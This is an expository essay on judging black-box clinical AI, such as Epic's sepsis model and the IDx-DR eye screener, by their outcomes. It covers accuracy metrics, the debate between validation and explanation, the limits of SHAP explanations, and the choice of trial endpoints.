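# Judging black-box clinical AI by its outcomes: endpoints, audits and their limits

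## Black-box clinical systems and the measures used to judge them

Many hospitals and clinics use software that turns data about a patient into a risk score, an image finding or a piece of advice. Some of these programs follow rules that a clinician could check by hand. Others are black-box systems, which means people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot usefully inspect what happens in between, either because it is too complex or because the maker keeps it secret. Clinicians already use many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and judge them largely by whether the patients who take them do better. Judging clinical AI the same way means choosing outcomes that matter to patients, testing whether the system improves them, and auditing the system for as long as it stays in use.

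The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used example of a black-box clinical system. It runs inside the electronic health records made by Epic Systems, an American company, and is used to identify patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Prompt treatment with fluids and antibiotics is associated with lower mortality. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's second version, which uses 66 features to compute a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the health system, an alert prompts the clinician to consider starting treatment. Epic counted 731 hospitals using the model in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction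 Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). A doctor who sees a score of 40 cannot work through the calculation behind it, so showing that the alert helps patients requires other evidence.

### Complexity and secrecy

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. The two versions of the Epic model show why these are separate conditions. The first, released in 2018, was a penalised logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of the patient's measurements converted into a risk. Anyone who had the weights could recompute a score in a spreadsheet, so the model was a black box to outsiders because it was proprietary. The second version, from 2022, adds up the outputs of a long series of small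 decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic could end the secrecy by publishing every tree, but the model would still be complex.

The legal scholars Price and Rai (2021), in *Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning*, point out that secrecy is the only source of opacity that comes purely from a developer's choice. A company may conceal the source code, the parameters, the training data, the training process or the finished model, usually for commercial reasons. Rudin observes that firms that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if a simple, readable model did the same job. Complexity also makes secrets easier to keep. Price and Rai describe how researchers sent a few thousand queries to a prediction service and trained a near-copy on the answers, but commentators doubt that this would work on more complex models.

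Price and Rai also distinguish non-intuitiveness, where experts can see the rule but can't make sense of it. Their example is a model that predicts response to a drug partly from what people eat for breakfast. The link might be a statistical accident, or it might reflect grapefruit, which interferes with certain drugs. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, also counts technical illiteracy as a form of opacity. By that measure, even a published regression is a black box to a nurse who hasn't been taught to read one.

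Even when the model is a black box, the hospital's own records hold the patient's data, the scores with their times, the clinicians' orders and the patient's outcome. Wong and colleagues used such records for 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. They compared the timing of the scores with when staff first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Without opening the model, they could test whether the score rose before sepsis began and, as a harder and more useful test, whether it rose before clinicians suspected it.

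### Labels and reference standards

Every accuracy figure compares a system's output with a label, the recorded answer for that case. The label comes from a procedure called the reference standard, which may be a biopsy, an expert panel or a year of follow-up. IDx-DR, a system that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, had a fairly good reference standard. Three expert readers graded the images without seeing the system's output, and the majority grade became the label, according to *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023).

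Sepsis is harder to label because no single test confirms it. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that a computer can apply to hospital records. It counts a patient as having a suspected infection if clinicians both took a culture and gave antibiotics within a set period, and as having sepsis if a standard organ-failure score also rose by at least two points around that time. These labels don't always match what physicians conclude from the charts. They also depend on what the staff did. If the model flags a septic patient but staff ignore the alert and never culture or treat the patient, the patient gets no sepsis label and the alert counts as a false alarm.

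Two parties can score the same model differently even when both calculate correctly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's model. One of the team later said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he disagreed with its label for sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he thought were too imprecise to mean much to a patient or a hospital.

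### Operating point, sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Most systems produce a number, and someone has to choose the cut-off, called the operating point, at which clinicians act on it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that this choice should rest on medical grounds, not on which value gives the best statistic. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Advising advanced surgery at a probability of 10% or more means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a real cancer. Clinicians from different countries named cut-offs from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting up to 19 and up to 1.5 unnecessary operations per cancer, respectively.

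Epic's score is not a probability, so a cut-off of 25 does not mean a 25% risk of sepsis. The same cut-off also performs differently across health systems. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, one health system needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases and another needed 37, each using its own locally tuned copy of the model.

Once the operating point is set, three proportions describe the result:

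- Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the system flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who turn out to be sick.

On their own, sensitivity and specificity can be badly misleading for a rare condition. Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 10,000 patients, 2% of whom are sick.

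| | Sick | Not sick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| No alert | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The system finds 180 of the 200 sick patients. It also raises 980 false alerts, because 10% of a very large healthy group is a lot of people. The positive predictive value is 180 divided by 1,160, or 15.5%. In general, with *p* for the share of patients who are sick:

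positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The system would need a specificity of about 98.2% at the same sensitivity to produce only one false alert for each true one. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is not useful here, because this system scores 90% and one that never raised an alert would score 98%.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90% in its trial, very close to the invented system above, yet McCradden and colleagues give its positive predictive value as 73%, because 24% of the people in that calculation had the disease. In a population where 2% have it, the same device would have a positive predictive value of about 15%. Real sepsis alerts are near the low end. Tuttle and colleagues found a value of 14.5% in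 a hospital network where sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. Whether six false alerts for each true one is too many depends on what an alert sets off. Giving a course of antibiotics to a patient without an infection is more serious than having a nurse take a second look.

### AUC and calibration

Sensitivity and specificity both change with the operating point. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is a convenient headline figure because it depends only on how the system ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

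The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC on their data unchanged at 0.91. Yet a woman almost certain to have cancer would then get an estimate below 1%, and anyone following the model would decide against advanced surgery.

Checking calibration reveals that kind of failure. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. For example, about one in five patients given a 20% risk should turn out to have the condition. The simplest check compares the average prediction with the overall event rate, but it is weak on its own because a model that gave every patient the average risk would pass. A useful model must be well calibrated and also distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, and Van Calster and colleagues stress that a model can do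 either without the other.

They are equally firm that the AUC and calibration together do not justify using a model. No AUC value is enough to show that a model is useful, because neither measure accounts for how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to operate on a benign tumour. Net benefit accounts for this difference by weighting false positives before subtracting them from true positives. But it assumes that everyone follows the model's recommendations, and clinicians do not always do so.

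### From output to patient outcome

A clinical model's effect on a patient depends on the system around it. The model produces a score, the operating point determines which scores trigger alerts, and the record software shows each alert to someone who may or may not act on it. Acting on the alert helps only if a treatment exists and is given early enough to make a difference.

Extending the table's invented figures shows how the links multiply. Suppose that clinicians had already started treating 100 of the 180 sick patients when the alert appeared, so it gave them new information about only 80. If staff act on half of those 80 alerts, 40 patients get earlier treatment, and if earlier treatment saves one patient in 20, the system prevents two deaths. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 95%, with everything else unchanged, would increase the expected number of deaths prevented from 2 to about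 2.1. Persuading staff to act on every true alert would instead double it to four. On these assumptions, a hospital would do better to work on the response than on the model, but it could not learn this from accuracy figures.

Small choices about display can matter as much. Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for some hours to avoid repeated false alarms. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute without changing the model, the AUC of the individual predictions fell to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later warnings for patients who went on to develop sepsis.

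McCradden and colleagues call the whole combination an "intervention ensemble", a term that they take from writing on drug development. A drug does nothing useful by itself. Whether it cures, poisons or has no effect depends on the indication, the dose, the schedule and the choice of patients, and a trial tests the drug together with all of these. They want the same for clinical AI, and list six things that someone must specify and support with evidence:

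- the use case, meaning the problem the system addresses and how it should bring a benefit
- the task it performs and how its output enters a clinical decision
- the performance it must reach, compared with the alternatives
- its performance in different groups of patients
- the conditions under which it works and those under which it fails
- a plan for monitoring it in use

IDx-DR does well on much of this list. Its trial fixed the minimum sensitivity and specificity in advance, at 75% and 77.5%, and tested the system in primary care with a standard camera and operators who had four hours of training. But when McCradden and colleagues wrote, nobody had directly tested whether patients screened with IDx-DR reached a specialist sooner or lost less of their sight. Quicker referral would itself be only a surrogate endpoint, which researchers measure because they expect it to predict the outcome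 that patients feel.

The evidence on the Epic model has a similar gap. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At the University of Michigan, 30.1% of the sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues had to leave them out of their accuracy figures. Their study also was not designed to show whether the alert reduces deaths. The role of the people around the model is even harder to capture in such figures. Sepsis Watch, another hospital alert, depended heavily on nurses who pressed care teams to respond to it, according to fieldwork that McCradden and colleagues cite, so a hospital that bought only the software would not have the same system.

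Drift is change over time in the patients, data, care or model that alters how well a clinical AI system works. A new scanner, an update to the record software, a revised treatment guideline or a pandemic can cause it.

Evidence about these systems comes in several forms, some closer to patient outcomes than others. Tests on recorded cases compare outputs with labels. Randomised trials compare what happens to patients with and without the system, and monitoring tracks the system after deployment. Experiments on models test which conditions make them fail. Incident reports record problems that staff noticed, and surveys record what hospitals check.

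## Whether good results can stand in for an explanation

Tests, trials and monitoring can show how often a system is right and whether patients do better with it, but not why it gave one patient a score of 40. People disagree about whether a doctor needs to know why, and the answer determines how far outcome evidence can justify using the system.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two main positions and states each as a condition:

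- On the Validation View, if a black-box device has met the standards that medicine uses to judge the safety and reliability of drugs and devices, a clinician is justified in using its output in a decision.
- On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using a black-box output only if she has a post-hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced it.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, generated afterwards by a second method. It might be a heat map laid over an X-ray or a ranking of the patient's measurements by their influence on the score.

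On the Validation View, testing is sufficient, while on the Explanation View, an explanation is necessary but not always sufficient. The two views therefore conflict only over a system that has passed its tests but comes without an explanation. One could also reject both and hold that every system needs testing and that some decisions need an explanation as well. Holm's final position is close to this.

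Whether good results can stand in for an explanation depends largely on how clinicians use the output. Holm accepts that they may be justified in counting a validated output among their reasons, and perhaps even obliged to. Letting the output alone settle the decision is much harder to justify. A doctor who orders a blood test partly because of a sepsis alert needs less justification than one who withholds antibiotics only because no alert appeared.

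### The argument from drugs

The main argument for the Validation View starts from the way medicine treats drugs. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls the position reliabilism and describes its rationale as a consistency argument, since it asks that AI meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Medicine accepts treatments whose mechanism nobody knows when good trials show that they help patients.
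2. Black-box AI is like those treatments in the respects that make this acceptable.
3. So medicine should accept black-box AI when equally good evidence shows that it helps patients.

The first premise has plenty of support. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, collects the usual examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Electroconvulsive therapy is highly effective against severe depression, but nobody can say why.

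Medicine has also used treatments with convincing explanations that only outcome data showed to be wrong. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, review the debate and quote two such cases. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials showed that the theory was false. Doctors also gave some heart attack patients drugs to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, but the drugs increased deaths from those rhythms.

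Cinà, Röber and colleagues object in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) that medicine's tolerance of such ignorance does not make it desirable, and that researchers should try to find out why treatments work. That is reasonable, but it doesn't defeat the premise, because researchers can study how lithium works while patients go on taking it.

A more awkward limit of the premise is that it concerns treatments with good trials behind them. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current explanation methods can support decisions about individual patients. In a passage that Holm quotes, they call instead for rigorous validation in as many different populations as possible, to show that patient outcomes improve and that marginalised groups do not bear a disproportionate share of the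 harm. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) likewise bases trust on rigorous validation, along with studies of how a model affects doctors' and patients' decisions.

Few systems meet these demanding standards, because randomised trials of clinical AI are scarce. Even the trial of IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, measured accuracy and not whether patients kept their sight. If applied strictly, the drug argument therefore supports far fewer black-box systems than hospitals now use.

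### How models differ from drugs

The second premise is weaker. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, but a model gives different advice for different inputs, so a trial of the model averages the results of many different pieces of advice. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 patients have some uncommon condition, and a model is right for half of them and for 96% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still 95.1%. A doctor who applied that figure to one of the 200 would greatly overestimate the chance that the model was right.

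Another objection, which Blackman and Veerapen quote, is that a drug's effect in a trial often carries over to ordinary practice, whereas a model may fail in another hospital in the same city because the patients or the data differ. The example is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many of the images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand.

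Another difference is that aspirin always contains the same active molecule, while a developer can change an AI model's method and keep its name. Epic did this with its sepsis model, so a hospital that relied on the 2021 study of the first version had no evidence about the second.

The difference between drugs and AI models is partly one of degree. People respond differently to the same drug, and Cinà and colleagues point out that drug trials often enrol unrepresentative patients and quickly go out of date. But a model can change in more ways than a drug can, and some of those changes leave no visible sign.

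Defenders of the Validation View can accept all of this and reply that it calls for continued validation rather than explanation. Blackman and Veerapen argue that poor performance on new patients comes from faults in the algorithm and its training data, and that people can find these faults by examining how the developer built and tested the model. An explanation does not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere, and a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer. In the Thai hospital, a heat map would have been little help with an image too dark to grade. Testing the system under the clinic's own lighting would have exposed the problem before any patient depended on it.

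The reply seems right, but it makes the Validation View more demanding. Holm writes that the device "has been validated", which suggests that validating it once is enough. If the model, the patients or the equipment can change, someone has to keep validating it. That takes time, because a hospital must wait for outcomes to occur and then label them, and errors confined to a small group of patients may take years to show up in the totals. A clinician who sees an absurd reason on the screen could report it the same day. Cinà and colleagues argue on this basis that individual users should have a part in monitoring.

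Another objection to the comparison with lithium is that a doctor who may not know how the drug works still knows which factors led her to prescribe it, and can hold back if her patient is very unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can make the same check on a black-box model by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. That works only if the developer has described the data in enough detail. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to this check than complexity, since a company could publish the ages, diagnoses and ethnic groups of its training patients without making its model any easier to understand.

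Cinà and colleagues call the drug analogy "misguided" and prefer to compare AI with a radiography machine. Only specialists may operate such a machine, because complex tools can fail in ways that users need to control, which takes some knowledge of how the tools work inside. But some of that knowledge can come from testing. An operator can learn that an eye-screening system fails on dark photographs, without knowing anything about its parameters.

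Blackman and Veerapen compare black-box AI to clinical practice guidelines, a closer match than medical scanners, whose physics radiologists understand. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, yet doctors still consult them without feeling bound by them. The comparison supports treating a model's output as advice. It helps less with the lack of explanation, because the experts behind a guideline can state and defend their reasons.

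### The trouble with post-hoc explanations

If clinicians could have trustworthy explanations without drawbacks, hardly anyone would refuse them. Much of the resistance to the Explanation View comes from doubts about the explanations now available.

One doubt is what Holm calls the interpretability gap. A heat map of a lung scan marks the areas that most influenced the output, but not which features of those areas mattered. The clinician has to infer that, and she will probably assume the model responded to what she would have looked for herself. Holm thinks adding text that names the relevant features would narrow the gap. Cinà and colleagues consider it mainly a problem with images, in which a single pixel means nothing. Individual features in health records have clear meanings, so a doctor who learns that a patient's glucose and body mass index drove a prediction has something to assess.

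Another doubt is whether post-hoc explanations are faithful to the model. Rudin argues that they must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect match would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Holm replies that science is full of useful simplifications. The ideal gas law is not exactly true of any gas, yet it helps people understand how gases behave. An inexact explanation can therefore be a good one, but physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down, while a doctor looking at a heat map has no similar guide to when it is wrong. Holm himself says that the real challenge is to produce explanations that meet the standards of validated scientific models.

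Some evidence also suggests that people find explanations convincing whether or not they contain any information. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) report it in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, although it counts against their own position. In one study, explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring results for untrained models. In another, empty explanations produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

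Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, show that an explanation can mislead people even when it describes the model correctly. They simulated patients, which meant that they decided what caused what and could compare the explanation with the truth. In their simulation:

- smoking raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure causes kidney disease
- older age causes kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely
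- diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect of its own on the kidneys

The team then trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients to diagnose kidney disease from four facts: smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescription. Like the second version of Epic's sepsis model, it adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. On 100,000 further simulated cases it had an AUC of 0.80 and was well calibrated, which made it a decent model by the measures in the previous section.

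The team used SHAP to explain the model. SHAP is a common method that takes the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. For three features, the results conflict with the causes the team had built in.

| Feature | Role in the simulation | What SHAP showed |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | No effect on the kidneys | The strongest predictor, raising the predicted risk |
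| Age | Raises the risk | Lowers the predicted risk |
| Smoking | Raises the risk through blood pressure | The weakest predictor |

Insulin ranked first because the data did not record diabetes, and an insulin prescription was the best available sign of it. Smoking ranked last because it added little once the model had each patient's blood pressure.

The result for age is harder to see, so an example with invented figures may help. Suppose 50 of 1,000 younger people and 100 of 1,000 older people have kidney disease. Everyone with kidney disease goes into hospital, and so do 10% of the other younger people and 50% of the other older people, who have many more reasons to be admitted. The hospital then has 145 younger patients, 34% of whom have kidney disease, and 550 older patients, 18% of whom have it. Older people therefore have twice the risk of younger people in the population, but about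 half the risk among hospital patients. Both comparisons are correct, and a model used only on hospital patients should rely on the second.

SHAP therefore described real patterns in the model, but it is a mistake to read them as causes. A doctor who took the ranking as advice might stop a diabetic patient's insulin, which would not help the kidneys and would probably make the patient worse. Another doctor, knowing that age harms the kidneys, might reject a sound model because its explanation looks absurd. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* warns that clinicians may wrongly dismiss a model in this way, or become overconfident when an explanation matches what they already believe.

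Carriero and colleagues stress that people can make the same mistake with models that anyone can read. A published regression with a negative weight for age, for example, could mislead readers. Their result is therefore a poor argument for preferring black boxes to simple models.

The team also chose the causes in this demonstration, so it cannot show how often real explanations mislead. The SHAP results could still have been useful, since a developer who noticed the odd result for age could have worked out that it came from hospital admission and would probably not hold in general practice. Testing the model on general practice patients would reveal the same thing, but someone would first have to collect the data.

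### Shared decisions

Holm defends the Explanation View by appealing to shared decision-making. In evidence-based medicine, clinicians are supposed to combine the best available research with their own expertise and the patient's values. Shared decision-making is the part of this in which doctor and patient discuss the options using the same information, and Holm argues that a validated output may not be enough for that discussion.

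His example comes from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. An opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the side effects she can expect. She asks why this would be better for her than a less drastic operation, and her doctor can say only that the system is usually right. Most people would find that answer inadequate.

Holm accepts that a clinician may sometimes be justified in deferring to a system because of its validated accuracy alone. But he says more seems to be required where the principles of shared decision-making apply.

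Defenders of black boxes answer that informed consent has never required knowledge of mechanisms. Patients take lithium, for example, after hearing about its benefits and risks. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors often treat idiopathic conditions, whose cause is unknown, and that the literature contains no special concern about consent in those cases. They also argue that a doctor who has other knowledge about the treatment can use it to explain her recommendation, while a doctor who has none could not judge the system's explanation anyway and would have to rely on the system's record.

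That dilemma leaves out the doctor who can spot a bad reason but doesn't know enough to choose the treatment unaided. Still, the woman in the mastectomy case may need something other than an account of the model's reasoning. She would want to know her chances of survival with each operation, how certain those figures are and whether they come from patients like her. She might also ask what "best" means in the system's recommendation, because a ranking by survival alone gives no weight to keeping a breast, which may matter a great deal to her. Good outcome studies could answer most of these questions.

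A SHAP ranking would not tell her what the operation would do for her, which is a causal question. It might show that her age and the size of her tumour raised the double operation's ranking, but Carriero and colleagues' simulation shows why a SHAP ranking cannot be trusted to answer her question. Holm's example is a good objection to deferring to a bare recommendation, but a much weaker reason to demand the explanations that current methods produce. He replies to this sort of criticism that better methods are being developed and that it would be premature to assume they will not arrive.

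Holm also argues that no output can determine a treatment by itself, because the choice depends partly on what the patient values. This seems correct, but it applies equally to an output with an explanation. A doctor who knows why the model favours an operation still has to find out how much her patient would mind losing a breast.

### Interpretable models

An interpretable model, such as a short points score or a small decision tree, is simple enough for people to follow from input to output, so it needs no second method to explain it. Critics say such models are less accurate and that the resulting errors harm patients. One critic has called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that a blanket preference for accuracy can also be lethal.

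One argument for requiring explanations is that a model helps patients only through what clinicians do with it. The evidence cited is research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This tendency is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake and people who find it opaque. A more accurate model could therefore do less good if doctors ignore it more often.

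Suppose that a black-box model detects disease in 90 of every 100 patients whose disease doctors would otherwise miss, and an interpretable model detects it in 80. If doctors act on half of the black-box model's correct alerts, 45 patients benefit. If they act on 70% of the interpretable model's correct alerts, 56 benefit. The interpretable model helps more patients as long as doctors act on more than about 56% of its correct alerts. But this calculation leaves out false alerts. Doctors may also become more willing to act on those, so greater acceptance is not always good for patients.

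Whether clinicians behave this way is an empirical question. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite a study of pathologists in which some wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas, for which it "doesn't have to be very accurate". They also mention citizens' juries, in which members of the public weigh up a question together. These juries were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

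Choosing an interpretable model may sacrifice little or no accuracy. Rudin argues that simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as medical records often do. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as readable as an ordinary clinical score. Blackman and Veerapen counter that interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the best model overall. This is true, but the two could still be equally accurate. The argument also concerns the best possible models, and a hospital has to choose among existing ones.

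The case for interpretable models rests on a prediction about outcomes, that patients will do better when their doctors use a model they can follow. A trial could test this by comparing interpretable and black-box models directly, and someone who holds the Validation View should accept the result.

### Evidence that explanations help

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also rely on results in their defence of post-hoc explanations. They concede that these explanations only approximate what a model does. But they argue that human experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgements either, and that people still rely on them.

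Their best evidence is a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw heat maps with the model's predictions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the predictions alone. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is what an explanation should achieve. In another study, by Wang and Yin, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring regard this ability as a practical understanding of the system that does not require knowing exactly how it works.

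In other experiments reported in the paper, by contrast, some explanations made people more inclined to accept a system's output without checking it, and in some cases people and AI together did worse with explanations than without them. The paper suggests countermeasures, such as making clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's output. It also says that explanations are no "silver bullet" and that medical AI needs detailed surveillance after it reaches the market.

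These mixed results make it unwise to assume that an explanation is either harmless or helpful. A heat map can change what a clinician does, so a hospital that adds one to a validated system needs to test the system again. Even the favourable X-ray study measured accuracy at reading images, not whether patients lived longer or felt better.

### Clinicians in the loop

How much explanation a system needs may depend on who makes the final decision. Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases in May 2024 and analysed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable. They found no consensus and no trend over time towards either side, but they found that proponents of explanation often argued as if using a black box meant letting it decide.

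They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, mainly because patients have a right to understand and challenge decisions about their care, which European fundamental rights law appears to protect. They do not find it persuasive when a clinician weighs the output alongside everything else she knows, because the patient can then ask for her reasons and dispute them.

This distinction is useful, but a system isn't on the safer side of it just because a clinician is involved. The clinician also needs time, relevant information and real freedom to disagree. A nurse with dozens of alerts and a minute for each may do whatever the screen suggests. The review itself cites evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. A hospital can check how much independent judgement staff exercise by counting how often they overrule the system and how often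 they are right to do so.

The operators of IDx-DR had only brief training and were not equipped to check its results. Patients the system refers will see an eye specialist, who can examine them again, but those it clears may see nobody, so they depend much more on its measured sensitivity.

### One decision and the whole system

The two views partly answer different questions, so evidence that answers one can leave the other open. The Explanation View is about what justifies a single decision, such as whether this woman should have this operation, while the drug argument is about how anyone knows that a treatment or system works across many patients.

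Only tests can settle claims about a system in use, such as that it improves survival, that it still works in a new hospital or that its heat maps make radiologists more accurate. An explanation of one output cannot settle them, because the reason for that output may be excellent and the system may still fail in the next hundred cases. This is compatible with the Explanation View, which does not include the claim that an explanation is sufficient. The case for rigorous outcome testing therefore holds whichever view is right, and Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a "false dichotomy".

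Validation also helps a doctor meet her responsibility to an individual patient. If a model is well calibrated for similar patients, a predicted risk of 20% gives her a reason to act that she can state and defend. But the prediction reflects only the model's inputs. If these don't include an operation the patient had yesterday, the doctor must allow for it herself. To do so, she needs a list of the inputs more than an account of the model's calculations.

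The hardest case is when the doctor thinks the patient is well and the model gives a high risk. She cannot see the reasons for the model's score, and the model has no access to hers. She can compare the model's record with her own or order another test, but she cannot find out whether the score reflects something she missed or is a mistake. A faithful explanation would be valuable here, but the studies so far give her little assurance that the one on her screen is faithful.

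Explanations are less contested as a way to examine whole systems. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. Unlike a doctor with a patient waiting, an auditor has time to study thousands of outputs and check any suspicion against the data. In some experiments, inspection has exposed faulty models that had good accuracy figures. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers could also use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before the expense of a trial. They would need to be careful, because the simulated kidney model looked implausible but was sound. A strange ranking is a good reason to test a model on particular groups of patients, and the results should decide whether to discard it.

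## Choosing the outcome to measure

Before testing a clinical AI system, researchers choose an endpoint, the outcome they will use to judge whether the system works. This choice determines what the test can show. For a sepsis alert, they could check whether it agrees with the recorded diagnosis, whether doctors order antibiotics because of it, whether patients receive them sooner, whether a blood marker of infection falls faster, or whether fewer patients die. The later endpoints in this list are closer to what matters to patients, but they usually take more time and more patients to measure.

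| Endpoint | Cost and time | What a good result leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a label | Low if records already hold the labels; weeks to months | Whether anyone would act on the output |
| Change in clinicians' decisions | Clinicians' time, often on written cases; weeks to months | Whether patients receive different care |
| Change in care delivered | A live system, but hospital records supply the data; months | Whether the different care helps |
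| Surrogate endpoint | A live system plus tests or scans; months to a few years | Whether patients live longer or feel better |
| Patient outcome | Often thousands of patients; weeks to many years | Whether the benefit holds elsewhere or after an update |

### The ladder of endpoints

Agreement with a label is the easiest outcome to measure because hospitals often already have the cases and their labels. The review *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* includes a Swedish study of an app that assesses magnified images of skin. The app had an AUC of 0.960 for melanoma, but every lesion went through the standard work-up anyway, so the study could not show whether the app would change anyone's care.

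Researchers can study decisions without waiting for patients by giving doctors written cases, with and without the system. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) found nine studies that compared care with and without an AI system whose output reached clinicians. In one, 50 physicians worked through standardised cases, and access to a language model did not improve their diagnostic reasoning. In clinical use, clinicians may ignore good advice. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a tool that found 4.6 times as many missing diagnoses as standard care, although clinicians accepted only 22.1% of its alerts.

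Another trial in the review by Taj and colleagues measured the care patients received. It enrolled 598 emergency patients to test a sepsis alert that also notified a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. Hospitals already record these times, but earlier antibiotics matter only if patients do better. The trial also counted days alive and out of hospital over four weeks, which came to 24.1 with the alert and 22.5 without it.

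A trial of 22,641 primary care patients used a surrogate outcome, new diagnoses of low ejection fraction, which means that the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. The AI system looked for signs of the condition in electrocardiograms. Doctors newly diagnosed it in 2.1% of patients when they had the system and 1.6% when they didn't, a difference of five per 1,000 patients. This difference doesn't show whether those five lived longer.

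Death ranks highest among the outcomes to measure, but a good endpoint cannot make up for a weak study design. Four of the nine studies reported lower mortality, and three of those four were not randomised. The largest compared hospitals that already had a deterioration alert with hospitals still waiting for it. It found a 16% lower risk of death within 30 days, after adjustment for differences between patients. Other differences between the hospitals could still explain part of that reduction. Patient outcomes also include symptoms and daily functioning, which trials easily neglect. None of the trials in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* included patient-reported outcomes.

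The main reason to measure an intermediate outcome, such as time to treatment, instead of deaths is that the trial needs fewer patients. Suppose a sepsis alert cuts deaths from 10% to 9%. A trial needs about 27,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If the alert also raises the share of patients treated within an hour from 50% to 60%, a trial needs fewer than 800 patients to have the same chance of detecting that change.

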